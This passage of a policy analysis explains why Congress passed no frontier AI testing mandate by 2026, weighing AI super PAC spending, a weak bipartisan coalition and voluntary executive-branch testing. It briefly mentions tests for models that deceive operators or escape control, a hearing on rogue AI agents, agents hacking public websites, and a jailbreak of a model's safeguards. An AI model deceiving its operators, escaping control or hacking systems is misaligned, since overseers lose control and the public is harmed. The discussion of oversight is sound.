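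Leading the Future followed a model the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. Sledge describes how the crypto super PAC Fairshake built a huge fund, used it to punish candidates who wanted stricter rules, and gave money to friendly candidates in both parties. Most of the benefit comes from races where the fund spends nothing, because members who see a colleague attacked may avoid the subject.

Such a threat can work even though the fund is limited, because no member of Congress can be sure of not being a target. Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against one New York candidate, and its planned $125 million would have paid for only about 15 campaigns of that size. With 435 House seats and about a third of the Senate up for election, almost every member was safe from an attack on that scale.

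### The Bores race

The candidate was Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had co-written New York's frontier safety law. He ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. The two networks spent $21.3 million for and against him, by Sledge's count, or about 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries.

Most of that money supported Bores. Stan reported about $15 million from Public First in his favour, compared with the $8.1 million from Leading the Future. Those figures total about $23 million, so Stan probably included some spending that Sledge left out.

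Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman. Because Bores had written a safety law, his loss could frighten a member of Congress who was thinking of sponsoring a testing bill. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future helped defeat one advocate of regulation and elect someone who might vote much the same way. Bores also had nearly twice as much AI money behind him as against him, so it is hard to attribute his loss to money.

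### The general election

AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to figures that Stan took from the writer Molly White's tracker. A larger figure of $250 million, which also circulated, comes from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). It combines both industries' spending, and AI's share was a little under a third. The largest sum, more than $64 million against Sherrod Brown in Ohio's Senate race, was crypto money, so his win isn't evidence either way about the power of AI companies.

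The table shows some of the main races where AI groups spent money, excluding crypto money. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger regulation.

| Race | AI money, according to White | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
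| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million from Alliance for a Better Future for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 from Alliance for a Better Future for Susan Collins | Collins lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout in the primary; $612,000 from Guardrails Alliance against her later | Buckhout lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost |
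| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts in the primary | Ricketts won |

Stan puts the South Carolina spending higher, at $4.8 million from two super PACs linked to Leading the Future. The winner, Annie Andrews, had nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline". The groups supported only Republicans in these races, in a year when Democrats took both chambers, so the defeats don't prove that AI money was useless. But the nickname suggests that being the industry's candidate had become a liability.

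The super PACs seem to have noticed before Election Day that their money wasn't working. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Sam Altman of OpenAI conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

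### Whether fear of spending kept Congress quiet

The defeats of November 2026 came too late to explain why Congress did nothing before then. Fear of super PAC spending could explain that inaction, because a member deciding in 2025 whether to sponsor a bill didn't know how badly the super PACs would do.

But fear of AI super PACs can explain only part of Congress's failure to pass a mandate. Leading the Future did not exist when S. 3312 and Romney's S. 5616 lapsed in January 2025. Members had just seen Fairshake spend tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections and might have expected AI companies to do the same, but S. 3312 had been pending since 2023. Lobbying is the more likely explanation in that Congress. Tanglis and O'Grady counted 3,101 lobbyists on AI issues in 2024, although the companies developing frontier models were still spending little on lobbying.

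Several members were not deterred later, either. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 a month after Leading the Future's launch. Obernolte and Trahan introduced H.R. 9925 a month after Bores lost, even though both were up for re-election that autumn. Obernolte and Trahan may have had less to fear than a sponsor of testing alone, because Leading the Future wanted the preemption in their bill, and Hawley was years from his next election. Members in weaker positions may have kept quiet, which would leave no record to count.

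### An industry on both sides

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told POGO in October that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". That overstates it, because Anthropic has spent money on the other side. Albergotti's *Anthropic has been lobbying Congress to oppose a bill* reported that the company also lobbied Congress in 2025 against a ban on state AI laws.

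Anthropic's chief executive has since asked for something close to a mandate. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law requiring risk assessments and outside testing of frontier models. He also wanted the government to be able to block risky training. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed his September call for a slowdown, but that does not commit them to this plan.

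Axios reported in December that Trump's adviser David Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture". The term means an industry gaining control of its own regulation and using it for private benefit. Vance had warned of something close to this in Paris, and some members of Congress had already made a similar charge against Anthropic. "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors," the researcher James Andrew Lewis told Earle.

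In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, a Washington Examiner column, Carney (2026) thought "capture" was the wrong word because companies capture rules that someone else made. Carney complained that big business had created these rules itself.

Sacks and Public Citizen both distrust the companies' money, but they expect it to have opposite effects. If AI companies wanted a mandate to protect themselves and usually got their way, Congress should have passed one. But Anthropic would not be funding the other side if all the companies opposed a mandate. The industry is probably split, and the opponents of strict rules probably had the advantage because they only needed Congress to do nothing.

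Much of the industry wanted the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, but its defeat is consistent with the view that industry money blocked a federal evaluation mandate. Lobbyists could not get a major change passed when governors and voters disliked it, but they may still have been able to block a major change they opposed.

Disagreement among developers could also have helped to stop a mandate without anyone intending it. If one developer tells a senator that testing is urgent and another says that it would let the first dominate the market, the senator has a defensible reason to wait.

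### Evidence that would settle it

No testing mandate has come to a floor vote, so researchers cannot use floor votes to study the influence of money. They could instead look at which members sponsored testing bills or spoke in favour of them before and after Leading the Future launched in August 2025. They would need to compare members who faced a difficult primary with retiring members, who had nothing to fear from advertisements.

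Suppose support for testing fell from 40% to 25% among the exposed members and from 40% to 35% among those retiring. Both groups heard the same arguments and had the same president, so the extra ten-point fall among the exposed members would be a rough estimate of the effect of fear. The estimate would be uncertain because few members retire in any year, and those who do may differ in other ways.

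Showing that money kept a bill off the agenda would require documents or testimony from inside a committee chair's office. A draft with a company's edits would help, as would an email showing that the chair dropped a planned markup after a donor complained. Evidence that the chair opposed mandates before any company called would weaken the claim that money blocked the bill.

Some other technology disputes offer clearer evidence of industry influence. According to Bloomberg Government, lawmakers dropped limits on chip sales to China from the fiscal 2026 defense bill while Nvidia was lobbying on the chip trade. Nvidia had an obvious interest in the outcome, and lawmakers removed a specific provision. Even so, the lobbying may not have been the cause, because the Trump administration had also decided to allow the sales. No one has produced even this much evidence that lobbying blocked a testing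 bill.

The next Congress will partly test this view. The super PACs did badly in November, so if fear of them kept members quiet, those members should be more willing to sponsor testing bills in 2027. Republican sponsorship would be better evidence than Democratic sponsorship, because Democrats will have a separate reason to introduce bills once they control the committees.

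## The view that the bills' left-right coalition was too weak

On 15 September 2026, Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing independent from Vermont, both took part in the Pro-Human AI Assembly in Washington. Lori Trahan, the Democrat behind H.R. 9925, spoke there too. The same day, Roll Call reported that several AI safety bills had sponsors from both parties, but that none seemed to have a critical mass of support.

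The AI companies' critics on the left and the right agreed that the companies were dangerous. One explanation for the missing mandate is that these critics wanted different laws, and few of them held the positions in Congress needed to pass one.

### What each part of the coalition wanted

Josh Hawley thinks large technology companies have too much power and aren't held accountable for the damage they do. When he introduced S. 2938, he said Congress must not let national security, civil liberties and labour protections "take a back seat to AI" (Sen. Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025). Richard Blumenthal focused more on product safety, complaining that companies had rushed unsafe products to market without basic testing. These motives are compatible, and the two senators had already introduced a bill in July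 2025 against companies that train models on pirated works.

Marsha Blackburn, who joined them later, had another priority. In March 2026 she released a draft that would turn Trump's order for a single national AI rulebook into law while protecting children, creators and conservatives, according to her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

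Sanders wants to slow the industry. He and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, proposed to stop the construction of AI data centers until Congress passed a new law. According to Steptoe, the law would have to require government approval of AI products before their release, give workers a share of the economic gains, and require communities' consent to new data centers. Bannon would also go well beyond testing. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at almost everything, until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely.

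The coalition's members in Congress also disagreed about which part of the government should be in charge.

| Proposal | Main demand | Who would run it |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal, S. 2938 | Testing of advanced systems | Energy Department |
| Obernolte–Trahan, H.R. 9925 | Outside assessment of the largest developers | Commerce Department |
| Lieu–Moran, H.R. 9917 | Means to shut a system down | Homeland Security Department |
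| Sanders–Casar | A ban on superintelligence and federal approval of other advanced models | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |

The choice of agency affects how much the public would learn. The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, and S. 2938 provides for classified tests. At the assembly, Trahan praised her own bill for placing AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it", rather than inside the national security apparatus. Her objection applies to Hawley's bill, though she may not have had it in mind.

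### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

S. 2938 covers systems that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The Energy Secretary could propose another definition, but Congress would have to approve it. A company would be covered as soon as it took steps to start a training run of that size, well before the system was ready to sell.

The Energy Department would have 90 days after enactment to open its testing programme. Developers would have to join and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves). Testers would attack each model at least as hard as they expected criminals or spies to attack it. They would look for signs that the model might deceive its operators, escape their control, help a foreign adversary build a weapon or threaten critical infrastructure. The testers would give the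 developer a formal report on the risks they found.

The ban on releasing a system without joining would also cover open-source software. At the minimum fine of $1 million a day, a company that refused for a year would owe $365 million. That is about 7% of $5 billion, the revenue above which H.R. 9925 would require an outside assessor. For a company of that size, the ban on releasing new models would probably hurt more than the fine.

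Within 360 days of enactment, the department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, based on the test results, and update it every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to the Senate bill text.

"It's pretty modest, our bill is, honestly," Hawley said in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. His description was accurate, since no test result could keep a model off the market. The bill was largely a way to collect evidence for a later law.

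Other parts of the bill are less modest. Officials could demand the weights of a company's most valuable product. The Energy Department would also have to prepare options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalization. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described this as possibly the bill's most controversial clause. The clause would not let the government take over a company, but it gave Republicans who disliked regulation an easy reason not to support the bill.

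The bill's list of harms caused a similar problem. Besides weapons and loss of control, it covers serious damage to civil liberties, competition and the labour market. This gave both the left and the populist right something to support, but testers would struggle to measure such damage. They can test in a laboratory whether a model helps someone break into a power station's network, but whether it destroys jobs depends on what employers do with it over several years.

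The Senate's record on the bill is short.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | Hawley introduced the bill with Blumenthal as cosponsor, and the Senate referred it to Commerce |
| 19 March 2026 | Blackburn became the second cosponsor |
| 15 September 2026 | The sponsors' letter asking congressional leaders for a vote became public |
| 30 September 2026 | Blumenthal urged support for the bill at a hearing on another subject |

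The bill has no recorded hearing or markup. It seems to have had no House companion, a matching bill that would have let the House start work at the same time.

Blackburn was a useful addition because she sat on the Commerce Committee and chaired one of its subcommittees. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) said she might have enough influence to get the bill considered, but that the AI industry could still stop it. Three months later, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, she was the only one of the committee's 28 members to have signed on, and the committee had not acted on the bill.

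Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2026, after AI agents had hacked into public websites. In a letter, they argued that the attacks had removed any lingering doubt about the danger. "Congress cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer," they wrote, as Solender reported. By then the Senate was about to leave for the election campaign. Near the end of the month, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election dealt with electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

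Hawley could hold his own hearing because he chaired a Homeland Security subcommittee that otherwise dealt with disasters, the District of Columbia and the census. On 30 September he held one on rogue AI agents. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research works on AI safety, recommended mandatory evaluations both while developers build a model and while they use it internally.

But Hawley spent much of the hearing on a different bill, announced the day before, that would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Blumenthal was the one who urged support for S. 2938, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Two of Hawley's Republican colleagues, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, focused on competition with China. A third, Ashley Moody, asked about transparency and incident reporting, which was closer to Hawley's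 position but still short of a testing mandate. The subcommittee couldn't have advanced S. 2938 anyway, because the bill was with the Commerce Committee.

### Why the child-safety bill went further

Hawley sponsored several other AI bills in 2025, and one of them did much better. The table compares four.

| Bill | What it would do | Lead senators | Furthest stage on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, S. 2937 | Let people and businesses sue over harm from AI systems | Durbin, Hawley | Introduction |
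| AI Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | Make developers join a testing programme | Hawley, Blumenthal | Referral |
| GUARD Act, S. 3062 | Keep AI companions away from minors | Hawley, Blumenthal | Committee approval, 30 April 2026 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, S. 3108 | Make major employers report layoffs linked to AI | Hawley, Warner | Introduction |

AI companions are chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. The GUARD Act would ban companies from offering them to anyone under 18 and make every chatbot disclose that it isn't human. It would also impose penalties of up to $100,000 on companies whose chatbots have sexually explicit conversations with minors or encourage them to harm themselves, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal.

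The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22–0. Hawley told Fox News that the vote overcame a last-minute lobbying campaign by the industry (*Hawley champions GUARD Act as heartbroken families say AI chatbots allegedly pushed*). If he is right, the industry's lobbyists could not stop every bill they disliked, at least in committee.

It helped that Hawley and Blumenthal both sit on Judiciary, as does Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican and another lead sponsor. Before introducing the bill, Hawley had held a Judiciary subcommittee hearing where parents testified, including Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot. Neither Hawley nor Blumenthal had a seat on Commerce.

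But committee seats cannot be the whole reason, because the AI LEAD Act failed to advance despite a similar advantage. The Judiciary Committee handles legislation on lawsuits. The bill's sponsor, Dick Durbin of Illinois, was the committee's senior Democrat, and Hawley was a member. In August 2026, Steptoe still listed the bill as only introduced.

The subject probably made the difference. Bereaved parents watched the GUARD Act's markup, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Sen. Josh Hawley's office. Supporters of testing, by contrast, mostly had to describe disasters that had not happened. Even after the hacks of 2026, they could not point to a victim whose presence would make it hard for senators to vote no.

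The GUARD Act would also burden frontier developers less. They could train and release models as before, as long as they kept certain products away from children. A testing mandate would affect every major release, and the AI LEAD Act could expose a developer to lawsuits over almost anything it sold. Some Republicans wanted to reduce developers' liability instead. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming had introduced a bill to shield some developers from civil suits.

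Children's safety bills also had a wider set of sponsors. Steptoe's list includes at least ten bills about children and chatbots, from members of both parties. Cruz, the Commerce chair, wrote one of them, so he has a reason to give the subject committee time.

Even so, the GUARD Act did not reach the floor quickly. On the day of the committee vote, Sen. Katie Britt asked both parties' leaders to help get it through the full Senate, according to her office's *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Three months later, Steptoe's list showed no Senate vote. A House version, H.R. 8623, also had sponsors from both parties, but in June the House passed a different package on children's online safety. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that a Senate committee then approved four bills of its own, and that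 several senators had called the House package "toothless".

Outside the industry, civil liberties and privacy groups thought the GUARD Act's language was too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. The bill had a unanimous committee vote and a sympathetic cause but still did not pass within months, so a testing bill with three sponsors had little chance.

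### Four Republicans or thirteen

The coalition had its clearest success in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. Removing the moratorium required far fewer votes than passing a testing law would have.

Striking the moratorium took a simple majority, so if all 47 Democrats and allied independents opposed it, four Republicans were enough. Hawley and Blackburn were two of the four. To pass a testing mandate, the same 47 senators would have needed 13 Republicans to end a filibuster. Two Republicans sponsored or cosponsored S. 2938.

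Its supporters would also have needed Cruz to schedule a markup, Thune and Johnson to give the bill floor time in the Senate and House, and Trump to sign it. Opponents needed only one of the four to refuse, or 41 senators to keep debate open.

The sponsors' weak position on the Commerce Committee looks more serious when S. 2938 is compared with S. 3312. All of S. 3312's original sponsors sat on the committee, which approved the bill in about eight months. S. 2938 spent longer than that there without getting a hearing. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because S. 3312 was milder on frontier models and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, chaired the committee when it approved S. 3312.

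The coalition also never brought Cantwell, an obvious ally, into its bill. As the committee's senior Democrat, she called for independent testing in a Senate speech on 15 September 2026. Three weeks later she published her own plan, which Roll Call covered in *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). She and Hawley both wanted the federal government to test AI, but she was not a cosponsor of S. 2938 in June.

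The short list of sponsors may be partly a result of the other obstacles. A Republican who privately favoured testing had little reason to sign a bill that the president disliked and the committee chair was ignoring. This doesn't explain why Blumenthal was the only Democrat on the bill in June 2026, since Democrats had less to fear from Trump. Some sponsors add supporters in pairs, one from each party, so that a bill doesn't look partisan, but after Blackburn, a Republican, joined, there was room for at least one more Democrat. Most Democrats may have preferred other bills or not wanted to help Hawley.

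### Whether voters cared

Polls don't support the simple claim that the coalition was weak because it had no voters behind it. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published on 8 October 2026, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly.

That isn't the same as support for a testing mandate. Someone who fears for their job may think AI is moving too fast and still see little use in testing whether it can help people make biological weapons. But the poll does suggest that a Republican member of Congress who voted for some kind of restraint on AI would not have been defying most Republican voters.

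The midterm exit polls show why such opinions might still have little effect. More than half of voters said AI data centers were a major factor in their decision, and large majorities opposed building one in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

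Other issues mattered more. Voters who thought the economy was bad or said their finances had worsened since 2024 backed Democrats for the House, according to CBS News (2026). A data center also causes local problems that people notice, such as noise and higher electricity bills. If opposition to data centers led few Republicans to change parties, a dispute over who should test AI models would probably lead even fewer to do so.

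A senator therefore has to consider how many people would vote differently because of a bill, which may be far fewer than the number who like it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70 of every 100 Republican voters in a state favour mandatory testing, but only two would abandon their senator for opposing it. If the senator would lose ten votes in the primary because supporting it led Trump to endorse a rival, voting no is the safer choice. Such a gap would explain how a popular idea could attract so few Republican sponsors.

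These surveys date from October and November 2026, so they are poor evidence about the earlier failures. Far fewer voters may have had a firm opinion in 2024, when most frontier models could not yet do what later alarmed people.

### The move beyond testing

In September 2026, part of the coalition stopped treating testing as the main goal. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objected that the bill would apply to existing systems.

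Hawley's bill, S. 2938, also defines superintelligence, but it would have the Energy Department study whether developers were close to building it and what the government could do. Sanders and Casar had already decided what the government should do. A member who shares their fear has little reason to settle for Hawley's bill.

A stricter proposal can help a milder one by making it look like a compromise, and Hawley's bill, S. 2938, does look modest beside a ban. But a stricter proposal can also let opponents treat every safety bill as an attempt to stop AI. Johnson said on 15 September that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI". He was responding to the industry's own talk of slowing down, not to the ban, but the ban would make it easier to use the same reply against a testing bill like S. 2938, which contained no moratorium.

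Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. By the end of September, Hawley had turned to lawsuits and criminal penalties. That left Blumenthal to make the case for S. 2938 at a hearing chaired by Hawley, the bill's author.

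## The view that no mandate was needed

Many opponents of a testing mandate argue that Congress didn't need to pass one, because the government was already testing frontier models and could already act against a dangerous one. In their view, a statute would have added cost and delay for little extra safety.

Even if no mandate was needed, that alone would not explain why Congress didn't pass one, because members may have ignored the testing bills for other reasons. The belief that AI systems were already being tested adequately was a cause only if it led some members not to support a mandate.

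### The case against a mandate

Critics worry that a statute would fix in law a method that researchers are still developing. The threshold of 10^26 computing operations in S. 5616 and S. 2938 measures how much computing a developer used rather than what the model can do, so a more efficient developer might build a dangerous model below the threshold. Under S. 2938, Congress would have to approve any change to the threshold. CAISI, by contrast, drafted its agreements with developers to be flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

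The executive branch also moved faster than the bills would have. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, Trump signed an order on frontier models in early June, and by August officials had finished the testing framework the order called for. S. 5616 would have given the Commerce Department a year just to design its evaluation.

Sponsors can avoid part of this problem by leaving the details to an agency, as S. 5616 did. But an agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, collect comments and defend the result in court, which can take years. Congress could exempt testing rules from some of those steps, though companies would then have less protection against arbitrary rules. The objection is strong against a law that specifies a test or threshold, but weaker against one that only requires companies to take part in whatever tests officials currently use.

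Critics also think existing law already applies to AI companies. Trump wrote in September that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over them, Roll Call reported. In his June order, he told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud. People harmed by a product can also often sue its maker.

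Most of this law applies only after someone has done harm, and the criminal statutes in the order mainly target the person who misuses a model. None of these laws requires developers to test what a model can do before releasing it. The threat of a lawsuit gives developers a reason to test anyway, but that threat is weakest for the worst disasters, because no company could pay for the damage.

Tillis told Roll Call that the industry needed "a kind of Manhattan Project" to write the first rules. Letting the industry go first and codifying the results later is practical, because Congress would be copying checks that engineers had already tried, and the companies could hardly call their own rules unworkable. But nothing forces the companies to finish. If they disagree about how much testing is needed, they could spend years on a common standard, and Congress would have a reason to keep waiting.

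Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the free-market James Madison Institute, argues that the government needs no coercive authority because CAISI already tests models by agreement. He also warns that an administration could use mandatory review to hold up releases for political leverage. A developer with billions of dollars depending on a launch date might well give in on something unrelated to safety, such as how its chatbot discusses the president.

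Voluntary testing may even give the government better information than a mandate would. NIST reports that developers frequently provide models to CAISI with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets evaluators see the full extent of dangerous abilities. If the results could block a model's release, a company would have more reason to hand over only what the law required.

Some in this camp are open to legislation. Londono, at Cato, would accept a modest law, and Tillis expected to codify something eventually. But they all thought Congress did not need to require testing yet.

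### How the government tested models without a law

CAISI's predecessor signed the first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. CAISI later renegotiated both to suit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and staff from other agencies can take part.

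The White House then prepared an order on models with advanced hacking abilities. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May with technology executives present, but the White House withdrew it at the last minute. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* attributes the withdrawal to doubts among Trump and his advisers and to industry opposition. A leaked draft would have given the government access to a model for 90 days before release. The version Trump signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days.

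Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because developers could take part without delaying their releases, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*. He also said the order was meant for big jumps in hacking ability, not for every new version of an existing model.

The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the tests to decide which models were covered. Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether its model was covered, give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and work with officials to choose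 those partners. The public might wait longer than 30 days, because the partners would get the model first.

The order also says that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for new models.

Ten days later, on 12 June, before the framework existed, the Commerce Department used export-control law to order Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company shut off both models for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

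Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the danger. It understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, but it thought the method exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. So a developer could cooperate with voluntary testing and still lose its product days after release.

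The department dropped the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Customers began to regain access on 1 July.

OpenAI had meanwhile planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to selected partners. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the group included about 20 partners at first and that the government had to approve each one. OpenAI said in its announcement that it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

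Officials finished the framework at the end of July and discussed it with AI executives on 4 August. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework covered only closed American models with leading hacking abilities. In practice, this meant models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part. Open models from US companies, which anyone can download and modify, were exempt.

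### The substitution argument

Testing by the executive branch reduces what a member of Congress gains by voting for a mandate. A law would introduce testing of frontier models if nobody were doing it, but when the leading developers already submit their models voluntarily, it would only make that testing compulsory. The vote remains about as politically risky, because a Republican who supports the bill still has to oppose the president.

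Members of Congress on both sides can therefore leave the bill in committee without looking careless. Those who want testing can tell worried voters that it is happening, and those who dislike regulation can say a law would duplicate existing tests.

In September 2026, Hawley said the administration was doing "some of this informally." That is close to the argument that no mandate was needed, though he still wanted a law. A colleague less interested in the subject could easily agree with him about the testing and see no urgency in passing a law.

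Existing tests could also have made a law easier to pass. A statute would require little extra from a company that already gives CAISI its models, and a sponsor could present the bill as putting current practice into law.

There is little evidence that members reasoned this way. Johnson, Thune and Barrasso did not mention CAISI or the framework in the remarks Roll Call quoted that week. Trump cited the government's existing powers, but he also thought the danger was a hoax, so he probably would not have wanted a mandate even if the government had lacked those powers.

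The timing doesn't fit this view well either. If executive testing reduced the pressure on Congress to act, bills should have done better when there was less testing.

| Period | What the executive branch had in place | What happened to the bills |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to July 2024 | Biden's reporting order | S. 3312 cleared committee |
| August 2024 to January 2025 | The reporting order and agreements with two developers | S. 3312 and S. 5616 lapsed |
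| February 2025 to April 2026 | Agreements with two developers | S. 2938 got no hearing |
| May to early December 2026 | Agreements with five developers, the voluntary framework and the use of export controls | Several new bills, none past referral |

From Trump's revocation of Biden's order until the spring of 2026, the executive branch had less testing in place than at any time since the first agreements. A mandate would have added the most then, yet Congress showed little interest in one. Members introduced far more proposals after May 2026, when executive testing was at its most extensive. Alarm over hacking probably drove both the proposals and the testing, so the effect of the testing on Congress is hard to isolate. Still, Congress can't have done nothing in 2025 mainly because executive testing took the place of a mandate.

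### What an arrangement without a statute lacks

Supporters of a mandate reply that testing without a law can be secret and selective, and that a president can end it at will.

The administration has never published the framework. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested it in August 2026 under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

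In a letter of 30 October, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list that came with the letter. One record is the seven-page framework. Another, a draft of the June order, covers the legal authority for the framework, so the public can't check what officials think that authority is. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which partners were cleared for early access. The earliest is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's restricted launch and five weeks before the framework was finished.

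The government cited national security and said that the partner lists came from companies' confidential customer lists. Those are reasonable grounds for keeping some details private. A developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to pass them, and an attacker could learn from them which abilities the government feared most. But those grounds don't obviously justify hiding which kinds of model the framework covers. S. 2938 also provides for classified tests, but anyone can read in the bill who would have to take part and what the penalties are.

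In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system, in which companies need the government's permission in practice though no law requires it. Conner points out that outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect Britain's institute, which had helped to test Fable.

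Conner had warned of favouritism in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Without public rules, he wrote, an administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. It could also hold back one company's model while letting a rival release its own. He doesn't claim that either has happened, but nobody outside the government could easily find out if it had.

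Some on the right saw the system the same way. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as an involuntary preapproval regime in practice. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics preferred the order to a law under which every model needed a "federal permission slip", but warned in the center's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* that the order could turn into gatekeeping that protects the leading companies.

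The White House rejects the description "de facto licensing". In July, after CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials were deciding who could use new models early, a White House official told the network that the White House does not approve releases. That is formally correct, because a developer that ignores the framework breaks no law. But industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, and their concern is understandable after what happened on 12 June. The term fairly describes the situation of the three companies most affected, but it is an exaggeration for the rest of the industry.

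The coverage is also narrow. The order's tests concern hacking, and the order doesn't mention biological weapons or models that deceive their operators. CAISI can examine other national-security risks, but only in models that developers agree to give it.

The next president could cancel the June order as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's, and a developer could stop cooperating with CAISI. A statute would bind the companies and last until Congress changed it.

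### Whether executive action delayed a law

Bullock, writing for LawAI, thinks the withdrawal of Fable showed that Congress urgently needed to legislate. He takes no firm position on whether Commerce was right about the danger. He objects that officials were apparently caught by surprise and improvised with powers designed for other purposes, and that the company got no due process. He adds that an agency can't learn to regulate frontier models in a few months, so Congress should start building that expertise before an emergency. He thinks serious intervention may be needed within ten years, possibly within two.

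Opponents of a mandate can argue from the same events that no new law was needed, because the government had the model offline within hours of seeing a possible danger. They can also argue that if officials acted on thin evidence, as Anthropic believed, that is a reason to be wary of giving them more power.

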